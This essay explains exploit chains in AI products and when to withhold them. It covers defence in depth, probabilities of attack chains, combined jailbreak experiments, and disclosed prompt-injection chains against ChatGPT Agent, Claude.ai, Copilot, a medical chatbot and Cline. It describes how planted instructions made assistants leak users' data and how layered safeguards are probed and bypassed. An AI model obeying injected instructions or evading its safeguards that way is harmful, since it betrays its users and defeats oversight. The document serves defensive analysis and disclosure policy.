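# Exploit chains in AI systems, and when to withhold them from the public

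## What is an exploit chain in an AI system?

An exploit chain is a sequence of flaws in a computer system, each of which supplies something the next one needs. The term comes from computer security, where attackers have long combined flaws this way. For example, one flaw lets them in as an ordinary user, and another gives them the administrator access they need to steal or damage their target. Each flaw is often minor by itself. AI products have the same sorts of flaws as other software, plus some that are specific to language models, and an attacker can combine both kinds.

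### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot or coding assistant has a language model as its innermost layer, with many other components around it. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, largely by having people rate its answers and training it on the ratings. It should therefore refuse a user who simply asks for help with a crime, but the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, calls it an open question whether such training can be made reliably robust.

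Filters around the model are meant to catch what its training misses, such as a dangerous request worded so oddly that the model does not refuse it. An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Most filters are classifiers, smaller models that sort text into harmful and harmless, though some examine the model's internal activity instead of the text.

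A model on its own only produces text. Once software lets it search the web, open files or send mail, it becomes an agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. Permissions determine which tools the agent can use and whose data it can reach. They should limit the damage when the model goes wrong. For example, an assistant without permission to delete files cannot delete them, even if someone persuades it to try.

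The next layer is the surrounding software, which consists of the web page, the databases and the code that passes the model's output to other programs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that an application may build a command from a model's output and run it without human supervision. This layer's defenses include login checks, separation between customers, and treating the model's output as untrusted. They should prevent one customer from reaching another's data and stray text from running as a program.

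The outermost layer is account monitoring, which looks for abuse across many conversations and should stop an attacker who spreads a forbidden task over several of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes most of these layers in a current product, the GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection of abuse. The model also refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher-risk.

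Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, draw it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which one slice covers the holes in another. They consider every current technique flawed, but the stack much stronger than its parts. According to developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. Newer models do better. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves roughly one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

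The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines defence in depth as "multiple layers of independent safeguards". Independence matters because if getting through one layer makes the next one easier to pass, or irrelevant, the safeguards are weaker together than the number of layers suggests. An exploit chain takes advantage of this dependence between layers.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

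Several basic terms come from ordinary software. A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what it should not. For example, a web shop's order page might show any order to anyone who types in its number. An *exploit* is the method or code that takes advantage of the flaw, such as a short script that runs through the order numbers and saves the customers' home addresses. A *proof of concept* is a working demonstration that someone could exploit the flaw. A careful researcher keeps it small by placing orders from two accounts of her own and showing the shop that one account can open the other's order. A *patch* is a change that removes the flaw. In this case, the shop could stop the script from working by checking that each order belongs to the account requesting it.

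Language models brought two more terms. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards against harmful requests. For example, a user whose request was refused might get an answer by rewriting the request as a scene in a play. A *universal jailbreak* works on a wide range of harmful requests, and each study sets its own threshold for how wide. *Prompt injection* means planting instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a job applicant might add an instruction to his CV, in white text on a white background, for the employer's screening model to rank him first.

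The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while the attacker in a prompt injection is somebody who can write to a web page, email or document that the model will read later, and the user is usually the victim. Sources define prompt injection differently, which matters when comparing their figures. NIST calls the CV trick *indirect* prompt injection and uses *direct* prompt injection for cases where users override the developer's instructions themselves. Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" for any input designed to get around safeguards, so their half-the-time figure should not be taken as a rate for hidden instructions alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra makes separate claims about resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt injections.

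NIST attributes prompt injection to language models' lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream. NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that there is no way to fix this problem in current language models.

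So "patch" means something looser for a model than for a web shop. The shop corrects a faulty line of code, while a developer facing a new jailbreak retrains the model or adjusts a filter. The jailbreak then works less often, or stops working until somebody rewords it. This is presumably why OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its safeguards still cover them.

### What makes a set of flaws a chain

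Each flaw in a chain is a *link*, described by what it requires and what it gives the attacker. Flaws form a chain when one gives the attacker what another requires, so even ten flaws in the same product are not a chain if they are unrelated.

Take an invented office assistant. It summarises an employee's mail, finds documents for her and sends messages on her behalf. It has three flaws.

| Flaw | What it requires | What it gives a stranger |
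|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows instructions that it finds in incoming mail | The employee's address, and a day on which she asks for a summary of her mail | A say in what the assistant does next |
| The assistant can open all her private files during any task, even a mail summary | A say in what the assistant does next | The contents of a private file, inside the assistant's session |
| The assistant can send data to outside addresses without asking her | A say in what the assistant does next, and something worth sending | The file itself |

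The stranger sends an email. The next morning, the employee asks the assistant for her summary. The assistant reads the email, follows the instruction in it, opens the salary file and sends the file out. The employee, who has not clicked on anything or made a mistake, sees a summary of her mail.

An engineer who found any one of these flaws alone could reasonably give it low priority. If the assistant obeys the stranger but can neither open private files nor send anything, the stranger can spoil a summary. If it has too much access but follows only the employee's instructions, it opens files that she could have opened herself. If it sends messages without confirmation but follows only her instructions, she may send something by accident.

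The harm from two links depends on which two are combined. If the assistant obeys the stranger and has file access, it puts the salary figures into a session that only the employee can see, so the stranger gains nothing. If it obeys him and can send messages without confirmation, the result is worse, because he could get the other mail in that morning's summary, though still not the salary file.

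A chain also fails if any essential link fails, so the defender can choose which one to break. The obvious choice in this example is the assistant's tendency to follow instructions from strangers, but that is the hardest to fix, for the reasons NIST and Schneier's group give. Asking the employee to confirm every outside message would be easier and would stop the theft, provided that she reads what she confirms. As a general approach, Schneier and colleagues recommend assuming that the malicious instruction will get in and breaking the attack at a later step.

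Their paper uses the related term *kill chain*, which lists the stages of an attack, whereas an exploit chain lists the flaws that make those stages possible. They count seven stages, in which a malicious instruction enters the system, overcomes the model's safety training, finds out what the assistant can reach, persists in its memory or data, fetches new orders from the attacker, spreads to other users or devices, and finally does what the attacker wanted. Few attacks need all seven. The attacks in both research demonstrations they describe did not include finding out what the assistant could reach or fetching new orders. The attack on the invented office assistant needs even fewer stages, because a single email is enough and nothing has to persist or spread.

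### Three kinds of chain

The office assistant example illustrates chains of flaws *within an AI product*. The flaws are in different layers of the product, and often in different companies' code. For example, one company may train the model, another may build the assistant, and a third may run the mail system. These chains usually cause the same kinds of harm as flaws in other software, such as stolen data, fraudulent payments or a hijacked computer.

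Other chains consist of *jailbreak techniques combined against one model's safeguards*. The attacker is the user, and every link may pass through the same text box. One technique gets a request past the input filter, but the model still refuses it. A second overcomes the refusal, provided the request reaches the model in the right form. A third keeps the answer in a form that the output filter does not recognise. As in the office example, each link provides what the next one needs. The result is help that the developer meant the model to refuse, which NIST classes as "misuse enablement", separate from attacks on privacy or on the working of the system. Such chains are harder to describe in public without giving them away, because the technique may be just a way of writing.

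In still other cases, *an AI model finds and links flaws in ordinary software*, such as a browser or an operating system. When OpenAI's testers tried Astra on a hardened browser, it built a chain that began with the browser opening a file and ended with commands running on the underlying computer. It built another chain from several flaws in a hardened operating system, which gave an ordinary user administrator privileges. In a separate test on recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it found two unreported flaws and used them in a chain. These are OpenAI's findings about its own model, and the V8 results come from an access level it set up for defensive work, which is less restricted than the standard product.

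Chains within AI products and chains of jailbreak techniques directly raise the question of what to withhold from the public about AI systems. Chains that a model assembles from ordinary software flaws are indirectly relevant. Secrecy protects people only until *rediscovery*, when a second party independently finds what someone else already knows. A model that can find and combine flaws without a person guiding each step makes rediscovery easier, and there is no obvious reason why this would apply only to browsers. OpenAI already uses automated attackers to look for universal jailbreaks in its own models.

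### Degrees of withholding

Someone who finds a chain can disclose part of it instead of publishing everything or keeping quiet. The finder of the office assistant's chain could announce only that a chain exists in the product. She could add that it is severe enough to let an outsider take private files without the employee doing anything wrong. She could also describe its general structure, in which the assistant obeys instructions in incoming mail, has too much access and sends without asking. Or she could publish a working demonstration, including the email. Each added detail helps defenders know what to check, but it may also increase the *uplift*, which is what a finding lets an attacker do beyond what other tools and information already allow.

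Someone who finds an exploit chain can choose who sees it as well as how much detail to include. They can keep a working demonstration from the public and still give all of it to the company that makes the assistant, or to other companies whose products probably have the same flaw.

Under *full disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw publishes its details as early as possible. Supporters argue that users can then protect themselves and that makers fix publicly known flaws faster.

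In *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. During that period, called the *embargo*, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it confidential.

OpenAI's account of Astra partly discloses the browser chain. It gives the chain's severity and roughly where it starts and ends, but doesn't name the browser or describe the flaws. On September 1, 2026, the company said it was disclosing the two unreported flaws from the V8 test to the software's maintainers.

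## How do modest flaws add up to serious harm?

Security engineers draw flaws as a diagram to show how they combine. A list of the office assistant's three flaws, for example, would not show that together they lead to the salary file.

### Attack graphs

*Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) defines an *attack graph* as a representation of all the ways an attacker could reach a target. The graph consists of nodes joined by arrows, called edges. In the simplest version, each node stands for what the attacker can do at some point in the attack, and each edge is a flaw that takes him from one node to the next. A chain is then a path from the node where an outsider starts to the node where the damage happens.

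The office assistant's graph has four nodes, one for the stranger's starting point and one for what he has after exploiting each of the three flaws.

Each node has to represent everything the attacker has gained so far, because some flaws, like the last one here, require more than one earlier gain. This makes the graphs grow quickly. With 20 flaws, each of which the attacker may or may not have used, there are 2²⁰ possible nodes, or just over a million. According to *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016), this exponential growth is why such graphs suit only very small networks.

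For larger networks, engineers draw the flaws and the conditions they depend on as separate symbols in an attack graph, and a program works out which ones lead to others. In *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022), a step becomes available once all its prerequisites hold, and then succeeds with some probability. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Sheyner did much to popularise attack graphs from 2002 onwards, and researchers have used them to measure the security of whole networks since 2003. This work is about ordinary computer networks, but the method does not depend on the kind of system.

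### The harm is at the end of the path

Suppose the firm prices each of the assistant's flaws as if it were the only one. The prices here are invented.

| Flaw | Worst result if it were the only flaw | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions in incoming mail | A spoiled summary | $100 |
| Can open any private file | The assistant opens files that the employee could have opened herself | $0 |
| Can send data without asking | The employee sends something by accident | $900 |
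| All three together | A stranger has everyone's salary | $200,000 |

The three flaws, priced separately, add up to $1,000, while the chain costs $200,000. Pricing each flaw more carefully wouldn't close the gap, because none of the three alone can put the salary file in a stranger's hands. The theft depends on the file-access flaw, even though it is priced at $0 in the list.

Some published measures add harms together. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) multiplies the probability that an attack reaches a state by the impact of reaching it, then adds up these expected impacts along the attack's path. This makes sense for an intruder who damages one server after another, since the firm has to restore each of them. It would also work for the office assistant, but only if somebody had entered $200,000 as the impact at the last node. Adding up the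 three flaws' separate prices would still give $1,000.

Engineers can avoid the mistake by starting from the harm and working backwards. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes goal-oriented attack graphs, in which every path ends at the flaw that gives the attacker what he wants, and which contain all the chains leading to that flaw. An engineer who starts from the salary file and asks how it could be stolen will find the file-access flaw early, but she may never reach it if she works through a list of flaws ranked by their individual severity.

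### The chance that a chain works

A chain succeeds only if every link in it does. For three links, the probability is

P(chain) = P(link 1) × P(link 2 | link 1) × P(link 3 | links 1 and 2)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second term is therefore the chance that the second link works once the first has worked, which may be quite different from its chance of working on its own.

Using invented numbers, suppose the office assistant follows the stranger's instruction 90% of the time. When it does, it finds and opens the right file 80% of the time. After opening the file, it sends it out 70% of the time. The theft then succeeds about 50% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

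The conditions matter in real attacks too. Schneier and colleagues point out that a model may refuse a harmful request even after an attacker gets the instruction in front of it. But if the instruction asks for something the model would do anyway, the attacker has no refusal to overcome. An office assistant is meant to open files and mail them to people, so a figure for how often the model refuses dangerous requests would be a poor measure of the risk to the salary file.

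An exploit chain is at most as likely to succeed as its least reliable link, and each extra link that sometimes fails lowers the odds further. A chain of ten links that each work 90% of the time works about 35% of the time. An attacker with a choice would therefore usually prefer a short chain, even though a long one may look more impressive in a report.

This fragility helps the defender. Suppose the assistant asks the employee before it sends anything to an outside address, and she wrongly approves 5% of these requests. The last probability falls from 0.7 to 0.05, and the probability that the whole chain succeeds falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If the theft would cost $200,000, the expected loss from one attempt drops from roughly $100,000 to roughly $7,000, even though the other two flaws are unchanged.

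How long that lasts depends partly on how often the attacker can try. If the stranger sends 20 emails, and each has an independent 4% chance of working, he has a better than even chance of getting the file at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent, since an employee who has rejected one odd request will probably reject the next. But repetition still makes a large difference to measured results. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests how often hidden instructions take over an agent within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, at least one attack succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attack would produce the higher figure.

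The attacker may also find a substitute for the repaired link. If the assistant has another way to get data out that needs no confirmation and works half the time, the chain's probability goes back up to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36. The repair has then delayed the attacker only for as long as it took to find the other route.

Engineers can look for substitute flaws in advance by counting the paths to an attacker's goal. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) lists the number of paths among the standard measures, along with the length of the shortest one. A repair that leaves other paths open may achieve little, especially where an attacker can use several flaws for the same step. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) assumes that exploiting any flaw in a given piece of software leaves the attacker in the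 same state. On that assumption, repairing one of five flaws in a program leaves four ways to take the same step.

The best link to fix would be one that every path uses. In the office assistant, that link is the tendency to follow instructions from strangers, which is the hardest of the three to fix. The confirmation request blocks only the paths that go through it.

### When layers fail together

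Defence in depth relies on the same multiplication. Suppose a model's refusal training, input filter and output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss the same attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so one attack in a thousand gets through.

Now suppose that the failures are related. Each layer still misses 10% of all attacks, but the second misses half of those that got past the first, and the third misses half of those that got past both. The probability that an attack gets through all three layers is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 in a thousand, compared with one in a thousand if the failures were independent. Somebody who tested each layer separately would get the same three scores for both systems and could not tell which was 25 times weaker.

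Layers can fail together for ordinary reasons. Two filters that learned from similar examples will probably miss similar things, and a request in a form that neither the filter nor the model's safety training covered may get past both. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra is therefore only a starting point. Assessing the combined protection also requires knowing how many of the jailbreaks that got past the model also get past the classifiers, and the classifiers' average performance on all requests does not measure this.

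Variation among attackers has a similar effect, even if the layers have nothing in common. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and pass any layer 1% of the time, while the other half are skilled and pass any layer 19% of the time. Each layer misses 10% of attacks on average. A skilled attack gets past all three layers about 7 times in a thousand (0.19³), and a crude one once in a million. The overall rate is more than three times the 1 in a thousand obtained by multiplying the averages, and almost every attack that gets through is skilled.

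Attack graphs with several paths raise the same problem. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* treats different paths to a state as independent, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Before the office assistant's repair, the stranger had two routes out, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.36. If they were independent, he would have a 68% chance of succeeding by at least one of them. But both routes begin with the same two links, so if either link fails, both routes fail. The correct figure is 61%, provided that the two ways of sending the file out are independent of each other. Assuming independent paths therefore overstates the danger here, whereas assuming independent layers understated it.

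### Trying the dials one at a time

A combination lock shows why it matters what an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. Imagine a lock with three dials, each with 1,000 positions, that opens only when all three are right. Someone who knows nothing about the combination may need up to a billion tries (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), which would take almost 32 years at one try a second.

If the lock is badly made and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct position, he can solve the first dial, leave it there and move on to the second. He needs at most 1,000 tries per dial, or 3,000 in total, and finishes within 50 minutes. The only difference between the two cases is whether he can check each dial separately.

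If a layered AI system's responses show which layer stopped a request, an attacker can work on the layers one at a time, as with a badly made combination lock that clicks at each correct number. A developer can avoid this by making all refusals look alike, but ordinary users whose harmless requests get stopped will then have less idea of what went wrong. Published information can help an attacker in the same way. If a lock has three numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, someone who reads two of them in a report has at most 1,000 tries left.

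Unlike the lock, which has a single correct combination, a model's safeguards may fail against many. If one in a hundred of the lock's billion combinations opened it, a person trying them at random would need only about 100 attempts on average. The share of combinations that work therefore matters more than the total number.

### An experiment with combined jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published an estimate of that share in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from research papers, public code and online forums. The team wrote its own versions because it expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated originals. Twenty-three of the techniques could carry a harmful request by themselves, and the other 44 were additions meant to make the request more likely to succeed.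 There were more than 100 million valid ways to combine them.

The team could not run every combination, so it tried 1,500. A program put together 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500 by hand. Both sets drew about equally on the 23 techniques that could carry a request, so the tester's expertise went into choosing the additions.

The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the combinations first. A combination had to succeed on half of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, before the team ran it on all 72. It counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. This is a demanding test of reliability, but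 a combination could pass it even if it worked only for explosives.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

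About one in 16 random combinations was universal for Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hundred million possible combinations gave these two models very little protection because so many of the combinations worked.

The expert found about six times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as the random search did, from half as many combinations, so the expert's success rate was 12 times higher. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 26 times higher. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, whereas most of the random ones worked in only one.

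The expert does not seem to have found new weak points, however. Expert and random combinations did well and badly on nearly the same of the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Much of the difference came from the expert concentrating on a few techniques that helped and leaving out others that the random search kept including. Some of those added almost nothing, and some made success less likely. The team also limited how many techniques of one type could go into a combination, because too many tended to produce requests that the models could not understand. A longer combination therefore isn't necessarily stronger. This fits the formula, since each addition may lower the chance that the others work.

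The jailbreak components used in these tests were largely public already. The expert knew which ones to combine, and that knowledge raised the search's success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro from less than 2% to almost 50%. This matters for anyone deciding what to publish about a jailbreak, and FAR.AI kept the working combinations out of the public version of its report.

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what the team spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. It covers use of the model but not the labour of building the toolkit, so an attacker without the toolkit would spend a different amount. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first properly confirmed jailbreak. In the domains where they found any, this was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models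 ranked in the same order by cost on both measures.

FAR.AI's publicity overstated its results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) combines the two searches to report 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The combinations are distinct, but many must share ingredients, so a developer would probably not need 448 separate repairs. The technical report's cost formula discounts near-duplicates because of this overlap.

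Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of work on layered defences. They recommend layers that examine different material, such as the request, the model's reasoning, its internal activity and its answer. This advice is sensible because layers protect much less if they fail together. The experiment supports it only indirectly, because the team tested finished products from four companies, which differ in many ways besides their layers, and did not switch layers on and off to see what each contributed.

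### How far to trust the counts

Universal jailbreaks may exist even if a test of 1,000 random combinations finds none. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a share just below 0.3%, which in a space of 100 million combinations is nearly 300,000 jailbreaks. The true number may well be far lower, or zero, but the sample is too small to establish that.

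Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost. An adaptive attacker uses the model's responses to decide what to try next, which the random search did not do. The paper acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the omission matters most for the two models that had no failures. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team at the UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and found attacks that worked against both companies' earlier safeguards.

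Another set of tests, by Cisco, shows how much difference persistence can make. Cisco tried both single requests and attacks that developed over a conversation on 15 proprietary models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on only a few percent of the single requests but on nearly 25% of the longer attacks (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single requests but had the lowest failure rate on the longer attacks, at about 8%. Cisco's percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's because Cisco counted individual successes rather than universal jailbreaks, but they suggest that a ranking based on fixed attacks may not hold for adaptive ones.

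One person chose the combinations behind the expert results and did not tailor them to any particular model or domain. Another tester might have chosen better or worse. The 77% for Grok 4.5 shows that a skilled person can do far better than chance, but not how well skilled people in general would do.

The scoring probably made the counts too low. Automated evaluators classified each answer by whether it gave real help, and the team checked them against people's judgments of 600 answers. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers as successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The check used Gemini 3.1 Pro and older models from the other three companies, so nobody measured the evaluators' errors on Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5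 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is also unclear how many of these combinations are chains in the strict sense, because the published counts do not separate combinations whose techniques depended on one another from those in which one technique would have succeeded alone. The team measured how much each technique raised or lowered success on average, and the expert's results show that the choice of additions matters a great deal. This is good evidence that techniques can strengthen one another, but it does not show that every technique in a working combination was necessary.

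The evaluators also did not check whether the answers were correct. A jailbreak that confused the model enough to spoil its answers would be less dangerous than its success rate suggests. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, in which more capable models generally kept a larger share of their ability and the strongest lost little.

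The results also cover only particular models, tested in particular weeks. In biology, the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains, however, and did worse overall under random search. Newer models aren't always more resistant at the better-defended companies either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted what both models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

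## What have chains found in real AI products done?

### Two flaws that looked useless

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two traditional software flaws. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker.

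After further analysis, the team got past those protections by adding agent hijacking, CAISI's term for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and pose as the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

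CAISI's first judgment was reasonable for the two flaws by themselves. It was wrong because CAISI assumed the surrounding protections would work, and a flaw of a completely different type bypassed them. A specialist in ordinary software could easily miss that kind of flaw, and OpenAI credits the discovery to a team that knew both cybersecurity and AI agents. The team also had early access to the product, which helped it understand how the system worked, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws.

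OpenAI published its account on September 12, 2025, after the fix, and left out nearly all the technical details, including what the two flaws were, what circumstances the attack required, how many attempts the 50% figure is based on, and what the company changed. The account also gives no success rates for the separate links, so outsiders cannot tell which link failed in the unsuccessful attempts. Makers of similar agents learned that such a chain was possible, but not how to check their own products for it.

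### Getting data out through approved services

Two chains from 2026 are better documented. Both stole private data from an assistant and sent it out through a service that the assistant's maker had approved.

*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a chain of three flaws that Oasis Security, a company that sells access controls for AI agents, found in Anthropic's Claude.ai. *SearchLeak* (2026), from the security company Varonis, describes another chain of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files.

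| What the attacker needed | Claude.ai | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| A way to give the assistant instructions | A link could put text into the chat box that the user could not see | A link to the search page could contain instructions that Copilot followed |
| A way to get the data out | The restricted environment where Claude runs code had an approved connection that could carry data to an outsider | The web page briefly treated Copilot's answer as live content, and an approved Microsoft service could pass data on to an outsider |
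| A way to make the victim trust the link | A fault in Anthropic's website could make a link to any site look like a link to Anthropic | None, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address |

No single Claude.ai flaw would have made the theft possible. With only the hidden text, an attacker could make Claude do something the user had not asked for, but the text became visible in the conversation once the user sent it. The route for sending data out was useless to an attacker who could not instruct Claude. The website fault would have helped with ordinary phishing, in which a criminal lures people to a fake page. With all three, a victim could click on what looked like a search advertisement for Claude and press Enter, and Claude would send material from the victim's earlier conversations to the attacker. This worked in a standard account with no added tools. Those conversations can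 be very sensitive, because people discuss their health, finances and employers' plans with Claude.

In the full technical report, *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, Luz (2026) explains that several protections worked at first. For example, Claude refused to open suspicious addresses, and the restricted environment blocked connections to unknown servers. Even after the team found the approved connection, it had to disguise its request so that Claude would cooperate. Getting past Claude's safety training was a fourth link in addition to the three vulnerabilities, because the theft would have failed without it. Luz reports that the final version worked consistently, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

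Oasis published both documents on March 18, 2026. By then, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw but was still working on the other two. The technical report described all three in detail and included the wording of the attack. The fix stopped the chain as published, but anyone who found another way to give Claude hidden instructions might still have been able to use the remaining links. Disclosure rules therefore have to cover partly fixed chains. A version of the *Claudy Day* page dated May 27 still described the other two flaws as being addressed, though Oasis may not have revised that sentence. Neither document gives the date Oasis reported the flaws, so the time to the first fix is unknown.

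Varonis explains why its chain needed all three flaws. The first let an attacker put his own content into Copilot's answer. The second kept Copilot's safeguard from turning that content into harmless text before it could do anything. The third let the browser contact the attacker's server, which it would otherwise have refused to do. With all three, one click on a Microsoft link was enough, and security tools that judge a link by its address were unlikely to flag it.

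Copilot searches with the user's own permissions, so Varonis says the attacker could have reached the victim's emails, calendar and any company files Copilot had indexed. The worked example takes only the subject line of one email, but that can still be serious because subject lines sometimes contain the security code for another account.

On June 4, 2026, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which identifies the problem as CVE-2026-42824, its number in the public catalogue of known flaws, and rates it critical. The record states that Microsoft had already fixed the problem, that customers did not need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it. It describes a single command injection flaw and gives no indication that there was a chain. Varonis published the details of all three links in the chain 11 days later.

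Here too, neither source says when Microsoft learned of the problem. The only comparable figure is for Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it about five months later, in January 2026. Reprompt began with the same kind of link as the 2026 chain, and Varonis was surprised to find that it also worked in the enterprise product, which is supposed to have stronger protections.

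### From ordinary user to administrator

The security company Quarkslab built its chain while testing a customer's live system at the customer's request. It does not name the customer, and it demonstrates the attack on a mock medical assistant it made, a chatbot that doctors and patients can ask about medical records.

The first flaw was that the site displayed the chatbot's answers without checking them, so an answer could contain a program that ran in the reader's browser. A user could get the chatbot to produce such an answer, but only in his own conversation, so he could attack only himself. The second was that programs on the page could read the token that keeps a user logged in. Combined with the first flaw, this let an attacker steal only his own token. The third was that the site never checked who owned a conversation, so any logged-in user who had its address could open it.

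The third flaw made the other two dangerous. The attacker could plant the program in his own conversation and send the conversation's address to an administrator. When the administrator opened it, the program ran in the administrator's browser and sent the attacker a token that let him log in as the administrator. Quarkslab says one click was enough to take over the whole platform.

Quarkslab calls the individual flaws modest. This is fair for the first two, but the third would have let users read one another's conversations even without a chain, which is a serious privacy problem in a medical product. The system also had no effective limit on the number of prompts a user could send. This fourth weakness was not part of the final attack, but it let the testers try a great many prompts and look for odd behaviour.

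The model also plays a different role here than in the Claude.ai and Copilot chains, where an outsider's instructions made somebody else's assistant act against its user. In this chain, the attacker talked only to his own assistant, and the harm came from the site displaying whatever the assistant wrote without checking it. Quarkslab's main recommendation was therefore to check every answer before displaying it, which would have broken the chain even if the chatbot remained easy to manipulate. Quarkslab gives no success rate and does not say when, or whether, the customer made the repairs.

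### A chain that somebody used

Researchers built those four chains to test the products, but somebody appears to have used a fifth, against Cline, without permission. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations, according to its makers. On December 21, 2025, they added an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anybody could file on the project's public page. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes how an outsider could use such a report to reach Cline's published software.

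The agent followed instructions in the titles of reports, and it could run commands. That alone exposed only one password-like key, which Cline used to pay for the model. But the agent's workspace shared a store of temporary files with the process that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave files there for the publishing process to run, and so steal the credentials for releasing test versions. Those credentials also worked for releasing the version that everyone uses. The chain would therefore let a stranger send any software to millions of developers, many of whom receive updates automatically.

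The researcher reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and followed up on January 8, January 18 and February 7, but received only an automated ticket number. The researcher published the details on February 9. Cline removed the agent the same day, 39 days after the first report, and later called its response time "unacceptable".

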